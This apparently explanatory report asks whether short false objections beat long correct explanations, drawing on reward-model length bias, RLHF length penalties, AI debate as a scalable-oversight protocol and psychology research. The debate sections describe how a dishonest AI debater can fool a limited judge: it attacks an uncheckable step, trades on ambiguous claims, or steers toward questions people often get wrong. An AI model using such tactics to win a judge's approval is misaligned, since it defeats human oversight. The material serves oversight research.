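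Fein and colleagues reversed most of the effect. They averaged each reward model's internal activity over the verbose solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones and removed the resulting component from the model's calculations. With verbose correct solutions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy then rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the older model's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that the older model's apparent skill had come entirely from length. For the newer models, length is a plausible but unproven cause, because the removed component comes from comparing the same kinds of texts and so would also include any clumsiness or errors that the rewrites had in common.

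The newer models don't penalize long answers in general. On RewardBench2, a broader set of questions and answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.37. The longer answers there may be better, so the correlation can't show that the model is biased towards length. It also can't rule out that the model undervalues long, correct mathematical answers.

### What happens when developers correct only length

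Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length can also make a model more confident. They trained a small language model with RLHF, subtracting λ × (number of tokens) / 100 from the reward, and did four training runs each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. At the highest setting, every ten tokens lowered the reward by 0.8 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
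| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers by a sixth, as intended. But the model's stated confidence also rose while its trivia accuracy fell, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether its answers were correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty caused the changes.

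Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges add words, and that reward models favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues tested the second claim directly by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. The share that scored higher than an incorrect answer fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. A model that drops such phrases is therefore rewarded for both brevity and confidence.

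Raters favour longer answers, developers correct for this, and the correction pushes the model towards both brevity and confidence. In the training evidence, this is the clearest way that a preference for length can lead to short, confident and false statements. It depends on the developers' correction and doesn't require raters to prefer short answers.

It is unclear how common the problem is. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, which already scored verbose mathematics lower than concise mathematics in Fein and colleagues' test. Adding a penalty to a reward model with a stronger preference for length might do less harm. Accuracy may also have fallen simply because a small model that writes less has less room to work out an answer.

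Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without making another one worse. In some cases, the measure of length bias was also misleading. One published method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across pooled answers to many questions. Among answers to the same question, however, it left the four newer reward models giving lower scores to longer answers. RLHF compares possible answers to the same question, so the correlation within each question matters more for what a model learns.

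### An objection is not just a shorter answer

In the ice-cube puzzle, the solution is about seven times as long as the objection, so x in Arena's formula is 0.75. With the same assumed standard deviation as before, the formula predicts that the solution will win about 65% of the time if the two texts are otherwise equally appealing. If raters favor length, the false objection should also do better when it runs to a page, which is the opposite of the claim that a false objection gains from being short.

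The formula may not apply here, though, because the two AI models on a leaderboard answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, so neither answer is an objection to the other. Most leaderboard questions are also unlike the ice-cube puzzle. On Scale AI's leaderboard, only 4% of the questions were reasoning tasks, and many of the rest were open questions, small talk or requests to write something. A longer answer to these may really be more useful, even if length doesn't help in deciding whether the water level falls.

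Leaderboard data suggest that sounding dismissive is no advantage in ordinary chat. In April 2025, Arena had an AI model classify the tone of answers, counting slightly dismissive or mildly critical ones as "negative". Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative, and very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time. But the negative answers were usually addressing the user, who may have found them rude, and a reader might react differently when the target is somebody else's argument.

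An existing leaderboard could test this by showing some voters the usual two answers and others the same answers with a one-sentence false objection attached to the longer one. If the longer answer won 60% of the votes without the objection and 40% with it, the objection would have more than cancelled out the advantage of length.

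## The view that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend

Short rebuttals should often beat long explanations if Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Anyone arguing for a false answer has to defend the whole argument, while an honest critic only has to find one flaw in it. On this view, short objections have the advantage only when they are right, because a false objection is itself a lie that the other side can refute. Horne, by contrast, thought they had the advantage whether or not they were right.

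Irving and colleagues' central claim is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend in their debate game, though they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The judge in the game picks whichever of two AI systems, Alice or Bob, "said the most useful true thing". Unlike lawyers in court, neither is assigned a side, and both may give the same answer. If Alice's answer is right and attacking it would lose, Bob does best to agree. Irving and colleagues hope that training the two against each other leads both to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, with neither able to gain by changing strategy.

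### Following one branch of an argument

In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, although nobody has mentioned beaches, prices or the weather. A strong debater would have raised one of those if it could have won, so Alice's choice of the passport is evidence that the arguments she left out would have lost too. She can't switch to Hawaii either, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

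Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they branch. If a claim rests on three others, each of those on three more, and so on for five levels, the argument contains 364 claims, but a path from top to bottom passes through only six. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes describes one debater as having the whole tree of claims in mind, while the other goes down it looking for a flawed leaf.

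Debaters can also divide an argument that seems to run in a single chain. Alice states the intermediate result at the chain's midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the error. Ten halvings reduce a chain of 1,000 steps to a single step.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Barnes and colleagues give a small version, in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight. Each time Bob disputes a range, Alice has to split it and give a count for each half. Played to the end, the debate could go like this:

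| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 1–10 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 6–10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 9–10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 9, 0 in 10 | 9 |

Alice now has to claim that 9 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 times 3. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, or the judge would catch her immediately. But if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong half each round. The judge does four additions and checks one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

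Bob's part is very short, since he only chooses a half. Suppose Alice correctly says eight and Bob disputes it anyway. Every count she gives is then true, and whichever halves he picks, the debate ends at a number she has described correctly. So in this game, a short rebuttal beats a long explanation only if the explanation is wrong.

### A judge who never makes mistakes

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them, to show how far such a game could extend a judge's reach. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Without help, this judge can only answer questions that are easy to solve. If Alice may propose a solution x, the judge only has to check it. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins on question q when

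∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is a statement x Alice can make such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge H rules for her. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and lets the judge decide harder questions. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go, if the number of moves is limited. A novice can't tell from a position who should win, but can watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score.

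Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge has limited ability but makes no errors.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a judge needs to read very little. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step as wrong. He can't just say that the computation is wrong, because the judge needs a specific step to check. Suppose there are about a million steps, each combining two earlier values. Bob's pointer then takes 20 bits. The judge reads it, along with one bit for Alice's result at that step and one for each of the two values it depends on, which makes 23 bits in all. If the result follows from those two values, Bob's accusation fails.

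The advantage can reverse when the critic doesn't have to say where the error is. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debates in which each side can only reveal individual facts. Suppose an answer is right only if twelve conditions all hold, and each is as likely to hold as not. If the honest debater has time to establish only five and the opponent reveals none of the rest, the probability that the other seven also hold is 1 in 128, so a perfectly rational judge still rejects the true answer. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, the honest debater could instead claim that all twelve conditions hold and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey think broad claims of this kind are critical to the success of debate.

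Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with computer players and an AI judge. The players saw a handwritten digit, but the judge saw only six pixels, three revealed by each player. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when shown six random pixels instead. The honest player won 88.9% of the debates. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

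That liar was much like an objector who says "this is wrong" without offering another answer, and the lack of commitment raised the liar's share of wins from 11.1% to 25.6%. But the players couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, so the judge never had to reject a false accusation. The experiment therefore can't show whether judges would.

### One flaw is enough

Irving and colleagues let Bob win by exposing a flaw in just one of Alice's arguments, however many she has given. They need this rule because a debate that follows one branch leaves all the others unanswered. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise debaters who leave an argument unanswered.

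Under this rule, a Gish gallop works against the debater who uses it. A defender facing twelve false objections no longer has to answer them all and can refute only the weakest. Every extra claim also adds risk. If the opponent has an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of exposing a flaw in each claim, the chance of exposing at least one flaw in twelve claims is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

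Judges may find the rule unnatural. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point is misleading, but the judge may still be tempted to believe the other. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so that clear evidence of a lie settles the debate. Looking for a lie is easier than weighing two whole arguments, but Michael and colleagues point out that judges can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

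The rule also works poorly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose there are ten independent observations, each twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If the odds start even, the observations raise them to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If a critic shows that one observation was a mistake, the odds are still 512 to 1 in favor, but a judge who applied the one-flaw rule would reject the claim.

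Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the evidence can be combined by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure that it works in general, and they note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

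*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach, which limits how much a conclusion may depend on any few pieces of evidence. Suppose the judge accepts a claim if most published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one she is wrong about. Ten independent picks would catch her about 94% of the time.

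If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile, so Alice can lose with a true claim if she has no sturdier argument for it. The ice-cube solution is fragile in the same way, because its conclusion needs all twelve steps. If just one step were false, a critic who picked a step at random would have only a 1 in 12 chance of finding it.

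### Three assumptions, and how a false objection exploits one

Honest debaters can win only if they can find the flaws in an argument, and the judge recognises those flaws and rejects false accusations. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later called the original hope "overly optimistic", because debaters with limited computing power can't always find the flaws.

Even when the debaters know where they disagree, the judge may not understand the disagreement. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice falsely claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute until Alice is denying a single inference. The judge doesn't know what its terms mean, but can see that the conclusion follows from statements Alice has accepted. She can't retreat to an earlier mistake,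 because she has said this was the first. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about whether real people could do this reliably.

The objection about the trapped air in the ice-cube puzzle shows how the assumption that judges reject false accusations can fail. If the objector has to name a step, it will be step 6, which states that the room air lifts the bubble with a force exactly equal to the bubble's weight. A judge who made no errors would check this step, find it correct and reject the objection. But a judge who knows no physics can't check it, and the objection seems to reveal a flaw because it starts from true claims. Under the one-flaw rule, the judge can then reject the whole solution, even if the other eleven steps are sound.

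The defender could save the solution by replying that a patch of still air in the middle of the room also has weight but doesn't sink, so the air around it must be holding it up. The air in the bubble is just as dense, so the room air holds that up as well. The judge can check this from experience, and the objector has little left to say. But if the judge sees only the solution and the objection, nobody refutes the lie, and the central claim gives no reason to expect the truth to win. Kovařík and Carey note that debaters who are certain of the last word can get away with much bolder claims.

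A better liar would be harder to answer. In a debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. This is the opposite of neorich's mistake. The ice by itself does displace more water than before, but the ice and air together don't. The liar could mean the ice alone when the opponent disputed the extra displacement, and both when the opponent disputed the spill. The honest debater had very little space to explain this ambiguity, and Barnes and colleagues report that explaining it didn't work reliably.

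Kovařík and Carey's model includes a similar tactic, in which a debater reveals a true fact that seems to refute the other side's answer until several more facts show why it doesn't. If the judge runs out of patience before hearing them all, the dishonest side wins without saying anything false.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, but describes this as only an intuition. A judge's average error rate would not show which side of the threshold they were on. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions on which people are often wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of false objections to eleven of the ice-cube steps and 60% of those to step 6. The average error rate over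 the twelve steps is below 10%, but an objector who always attacks step 6 wins 60% of the time.

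## Whether brevity, confidence or detail makes an explanation convincing

If a judge keeps accepting false objections to the same step, something other than their truth must make them convincing. Psychologists have studied most of the likely causes, usually by varying one property of a text and measuring how much people believe it. Some of these properties would help a short dismissal, and others would help the explanation it disputes. Very few of the experiments compared a false objection with a correct explanation, so they show whether each property makes a text more or less convincing, but not which of the two a judge would believe.

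### Ease of reading

A one-sentence explanation is easier to read than a page-long one, which could make it more convincing because people can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read and understand a text, for truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) had 229 students judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". The statements appeared on a white screen, some in highly visible colors, such as blue and red, and others in less visible ones, such as yellow and light blue. Students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones true more often.

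In a later review, Schwarz (2023) argues that ease has similar effects whatever causes it, citing earlier reviews by Alter and Oppenheimer and others. Even furrowing one's brow makes a task seem harder. On this account, brevity should work much like a strong color.

But the effect of color has not replicated well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer. After combining their results with earlier ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

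The effect may also depend on how carefully people judge. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016), in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, asked 62 students to rate 40 statements from 1 (false) to 7 (true). They told some students to go with their first impression and others to be careful, and had half of the students keep an eight-character string in mind. Students going by first impressions gave average ratings of 4.21 to statements in high-contrast colors and 4.09 to those in low-contrast colors. Careful students gave averages of 4.23 and 4.33, but this reversal was clear only among those who had nothing to memorize. The researchers suggest that these students noticed the colors and overcorrected. All these averages are close to the middle of the scale, so legibility alone is unlikely to decide a dispute about physics.

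### Ease of understanding

Making an argument easy to understand has a stronger effect than making its print easy to read. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe an earlier experiment in which non-experts read arguments for medical claims. One version of each argument used technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. People who read the familiar words agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgment and felt less need to ask an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. It weakened but did not disappear when researchers warned readers that the topic was complex, and it occurred even when the source was obviously unreliable.

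Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found the same with animated videos. They showed 179 people summaries of four studies, either in the style of a scientific abstract or in plain language. The plain versions seemed more credible and made viewers more confident that they could evaluate the research. First showing people a video designed to counteract the bias made no difference.

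None of this depends on brevity. Plain-language summaries are about as long as scientific abstracts, and the easy and difficult texts that Scharrer and colleagues used in 2021 were all around 240 words long. A defender could therefore benefit from the easiness effect by explaining the same steps in more familiar words. In the ice-cube puzzle, though, rewording may not remove the objector's advantage. Most people know that a floating object rises in the water when it loses weight, but to accept the solution, the judge has to believe that room air holds up a bubble.

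The 43 students in the 2021 experiment all strongly believed that humans cause climate change, and easy wording made a text more persuasive only if its claim fitted that belief. An easy-to-read objection should therefore gain most when its conclusion already seems plausible to the judge, as the falling water level did to neorich. But Salzmann and colleagues cite studies in which references and details of method made a text more credible to laypeople, so twelve numbered steps with weights in grams might impress a judge who can't follow them.

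Repetition also makes a statement feel familiar. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, by 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for small studies with inflated results. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a repeated statement gets the higher rating in about 60% of comparisons with a new one. Repeating one sentence is far easier than repeating twelve steps, so Horne's sceptics may have gained credibility by asking the same question every year. Repetition would not affect a judge who reads an objection only once.

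### Fewer causes, fewer weak points

People like explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. People preferred the single disease, and when Lombrozo told them how common the diseases were, they needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose the pair.

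Preferring the simpler explanation can lead to mistakes. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 100, while the other two affect 1 in 5 each and occur independently. Then 1 alien in 25 has both of those diseases, which is four times as many as have the single disease. Lombrozo also found that people choose the more complex explanation when the probabilities clearly support it.

Later research is less favorable to simplicity. In *Evaluating everyday explanations* (2017), Zemla, Sloman and colleagues had people rate answers from an internet forum where users explain things in simple terms. People rated the more complex explanations higher. One difference is that Lombrozo gave participants a complete list of possible causes in her alien examples, while an everyday explanation may seem incomplete if it mentions only one cause.

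Simplicity in Lombrozo's sense, which depends on the number of causes, is also different from brevity. The ice-cube solution is long, but it relies mainly on one principle, that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The objection is short and also names one cause, the escaping air, so counting causes gives neither side much of an advantage.

Brevity could instead help by leaving out weak points. In *The dilution effect* (1981), Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict someone's behavior from a few facts. People made less extreme predictions when the researchers added irrelevant facts, as if these had weakened the relevant ones. One explanation is that people average the strength of the evidence when they should add it up. If a judge who averages gives one reason 8 out of 10 and another 4, the two together get a 6, which is less than the first reason alone.

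*The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) describes a related mistake. People presenting a case add minor points to strengthen it, but evaluators average the points together, so the minor ones weaken it. For example, a fine of $750 plus two hours of community service seemed less severe than the fine alone. In six experiments on drug advertisements, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) similarly found that adding minor side effects to a list of serious ones made the whole list seem less severe.

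The presenter's paradox seems to occur only when people see one version, which is how *The Presenter's Paradox Revisited* (Krüger, Mata and Ihmels, 2014) explains it. Anyone who compares the two penalties side by side can see that the longer one is harsher. Someone judging the ice-cube solution never sees a trimmed version, so dilution remains possible. But the twelve steps form a single argument, and removing an unimpressive one, such as "a gram of water fills one cubic centimetre", would leave a gap. Research on penalties and side effects doesn't show whether people average the steps of a proof. It applies more directly to the Gish gallop, whose weakest claims should make the others less convincing.

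### More words, more trust

Adding weak reasons can make a case more convincing when people count reasons instead of averaging them. In *The effects of involvement on responses to argument quantity and quality* (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a new university exam, either all strong or all weak. Students who thought the exam was a decade away agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who thought it could soon affect them also agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three, but nine weak arguments persuaded them no more than three did.

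This result is compatible with dilution, because nine equally weak arguments have the same average strength as three. Replications of closely related work have had mixed results. *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated experiments at many universities, did not find that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) found this effect after changing the procedure.

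People also find longer explanations more satisfying. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins asked 322 people to judge explanations of psychological findings. Greater length and irrelevant information about the brain each independently made the explanations more satisfying. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) also found that superfluous neuroscience makes explanations more appealing. However, people can find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

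In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from AI models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each answer came in one of nine versions, covering every combination of three lengths and three levels of confidence. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions had a median of nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

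People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. They also trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. The evidence for each difference was strong, with the data at least 25 times as probable if the difference was real as if it was not.

Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants gave the right answer the higher probability 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% after bare answers. Guessing would give 50%. The AI models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

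A confident nine-word answer resembles a dismissal in length and tone, but it doesn't attack anything. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a dismissal gains trust by sounding confident and loses some by being short. The same should apply to a true one-line answer, so neither effect favors false answers over true ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI's answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with an AI answer that was right or wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong ones from 78% to 83%. Agreement was higher for wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. One participant said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete",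 and 28 reported rejecting the AI's answer when there was no explanation. People spent about a minute on each question with or without an explanation, so the explanations probably didn't lead to much extra checking.

The explanations could also reveal that an answer was wrong. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People agreed with these wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent and about 73% when there was none. (These figures include answers with links to sources, which made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.) Leaving out the explanation therefore makes a short false claim less convincing than a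 consistent explanation would, but avoids the risk of a contradiction. This gives some support to the view that falsehood is hard to defend, although people still usually accepted the wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory.

### Catching a mistake in a short or long text

Judges may also be better at catching mistakes in texts of a particular length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 professionals 15 questions from a modified critical thinking test. Each question came with an AI-generated analysis and final answer, together 42 to 150 words long, and participants judged whether this output was correct. Eight outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final yes or no but left the reasoning as it was.

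The table shows the estimated chance of a right verdict, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Length of the AI output | Participant rejects a wrong output | Participant accepts a correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The results weakly suggest that people miss more mistakes in short and long texts than in medium-length ones. Short texts might give them too little to check, and long ones too much. But each question came with only one output, so there were only two or three wrong outputs per length on average. One question with an unusually obvious mistake could have produced the better result for medium-length texts. The intervals also overlap.

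The planted mistakes were also unusual, because a reader could catch one by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. One participant wrote that the breakdown seemed fine, "but then there is a switch at the end". A judge of the ice-cube puzzle has to decide whether a consistent argument contains a false step. The puzzle's solution, at about 190 words, is also longer than anything in this experiment. Friedman and colleagues note that they couldn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time.

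The low rejection rates may matter more than the peak. At every length, participants were more likely to accept a correct output than to reject a wrong one, which suggests that they tended to believe whatever they had just read. A judge who reads both a solution and an objection to it can't believe both.

### Sounding sure

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone described it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). They showed people two imaginary financial advisers' estimates of the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser's estimates matched how often the stocks rose, and the other's were too extreme. People preferred the overconfident adviser and thought this adviser knew more.

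Confidence can reduce a speaker's credibility once the speaker turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had mock jurors compare two witnesses. The jurors at first found a witness who was sure of everything more credible than one who was unsure about a minor detail. After learning that both witnesses had that detail wrong, they found the unsure witness more credible, since her doubt had been justified.

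*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident advisers lost credibility when people learned that they were inaccurate. But when this information was unavailable or cost money, people followed confident advisers whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying an adviser's past results, which could have revealed inaccuracy, when the adviser sounded confident.

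In a follow-up, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) found that the penalty for overconfidence depends on how people express it. When others learned they were wrong, people who had put their confidence into words lost their advantage, but those who had conveyed it through their manner largely kept it. A written dismissal expresses confidence in words, so it should be vulnerable to this penalty if readers learn it is false. But someone who judges the ice-cube puzzle once doesn't get to see what happens when the ice melts, and raters who compare AI answers rarely get this kind of feedback either.

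The defender can sound as confident as the objector. The twelve steps are already written without hedging, and a defender could add "I am sure" in just three words. The heuristic helps the dismissal only if the defender hedges, which an honest defender has reasons to do. Someone who knew that the lift of the room air on the ice raises the level by a fifth of a drop might write that the level stays "almost exactly" the same. This is more accurate, but a novice may read it as a concession.

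Steyvers and colleagues found that hedging can be useful when it reflects what an AI model knows. When they kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" for low probabilities and "I am sure" for high ones, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If a false dismissal had to come with an honest statement of confidence, readers' tendency to trust confident wording would work against it instead of helping it.

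### Finding fault

Criticizing something can make a person look clever. In *Brilliant but cruel* (1983), Teresa Amabile showed people positive and negative book reviews. Participants thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert, though less likable, even when independent readers had judged the positive review better and more forceful.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht found in *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019) that people expected cynics to be cleverer than others. But in data on about 200,000 people from 30 countries, cynics tended to do worse on tests of ability. The paper studies cynicism as a lasting attitude, so it supports Amabile's result only indirectly.

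Amabile's readers judged the critic rather than the book, and a judge could likewise think an objector is clever and still believe the solution. A book review is also largely a matter of taste, whereas the question about the water level has a correct answer. Dismissive answers do badly on AI leaderboards, where voters may take a negative tone as rudeness.

Studies of short warnings give more direct evidence that an attack on a claim can reduce belief in it without explaining anything. In an experiment that Salzmann and colleagues summarize, readers who saw a label saying that independent fact-checkers disputed a piece of scientific misinformation agreed less with its claims and felt more need to consult an expert. Ye and colleagues report that when people saw a false claim repeatedly, labelling it "disputed" did little to stop the repetition from making it more believable, while labelling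 it "false" removed the effect.

That result suggests a confident dismissal can persuade, but the labels had advantages that an anonymous objector lacks. They were true, and the first kind cited independent fact-checkers, so a reader who trusted fact-checkers would have had good reason to believe the label without further argument.

An objection might also remind judges how little they know. Scharrer and colleagues report that the easiness effect weakens when people learn that a claim is controversial. Judges who become less sure of their own understanding may find both sides less convincing, since the objection relies on an easy idea and the solution requires them to trust a difficult one. If they must still choose, they could fall back on length or on whoever sounds more confident.

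### How time and expertise change the result

These cues matter most when judges can't or don't think hard. Garcia-Marques and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, using repetition instead of color. They had 113 students listen to statements and later judge a mix of old and new ones, with the same instructions and memory task as before. The table shows the share of statements students judged true.

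| Condition | Heard before | New | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression, memory task | 75.8% | 42.3% | 33.5 |
| First impression, no memory task | 85.0% | 45.7% | 39.3 |
| Careful, memory task | 80.5% | 40.9% | 39.6 |
| Careful, no memory task | 70.8% | 46.1% | 24.7 |

Being careful reduced the effect of repetition only when students could also give their full attention, and even then the effect was large. Motivating a judge is therefore not enough if the task already takes up all their attention, as following twelve steps of unfamiliar physics might. Garcia-Marques and colleagues didn't report whether careful students were more accurate, so the students may just have become more sceptical.

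In the color experiment, students who had something to memorize seemed to compensate by taking longer. Those going by first impressions took 8.9 seconds per statement with the memory task and 5.1 seconds without it. A judge with a deadline can't compensate this way for long.

At Brysbaert's average reading speed, the ice-cube solution takes about 48 seconds to read and the objection about six, so a judge with only 30 seconds could read all of the objection but not all of the solution. The solution could then win because it looks thorough, as Petty and Cacioppo's result suggests, or the objection could win because the judge has understood only its reason, as the easiness effect suggests. With ten minutes, reading time is no longer the obstacle.

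People who feel knowledgeable about a topic don't seem much better at judging answers. In the GPT-3.5 part of Steyvers and colleagues' research, people who gave their own knowledge of a topic a high rating told right answers from wrong ones 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. When participants across the multiple-choice experiments rejected the AI's answer and chose their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Ye and colleagues report that relevant knowledge also does little to protect people from the effect of repetition.

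Expertise should help when it lets the judge check the disputed step. A physicist can confirm that the room air cancels the bubble's weight, so doesn't have to judge by the tone or length of the two texts. General analytical skill is a poor substitute. Most of Friedman and colleagues' participants regularly analyzed information or made decisions at work, yet they failed to notice many conclusions that contradicted the preceding reasoning.

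For a novice who has only a few minutes and no way to learn the outcome, the most dangerous false objection is probably one that gives a short, familiar reason. The sentence about the trapped air is easy to understand, sounds certain and starts from something the judge already believes. "This is wrong, the level falls" sounds just as certain, but lacks the kind of supporting reasons that made people trust answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. If the judge still prefers it to the twelve-step solution, the most likely causes are that the judge assumes the critic is an expert or found the solution too difficult to believe.

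## Whether a bare refutation works as well as a detailed one

If people want reasons, a bare objection such as "This is wrong, the level falls" should persuade fewer judges than one that explains why. Hardly anyone has tested this with false objections, but psychologists studying how to correct misinformation have often varied how much detail a refutation gives. They present a false claim, refute it briefly or in detail, and measure how strongly people still believe it. The refutations in these studies are true, so the results apply only partly to an objector who is wrong.

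### "This statement is false"

Neuromyths are false beliefs about the brain and learning, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. In *Correcting Neuromyths*, Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge a mix of neuromyths and true statements. To correct the neuromyths, they then showed some participants only the sentence "This statement is false" and showed others that sentence plus an explanation, with or without an image. A control group got no correction. Rousseau (2021) reports in *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* that the explanations averaged 56 words.

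The researchers expected the explanation to help, but the four-word label reduced belief as much as the longer corrections did. The effect was still there after a week and after a month.

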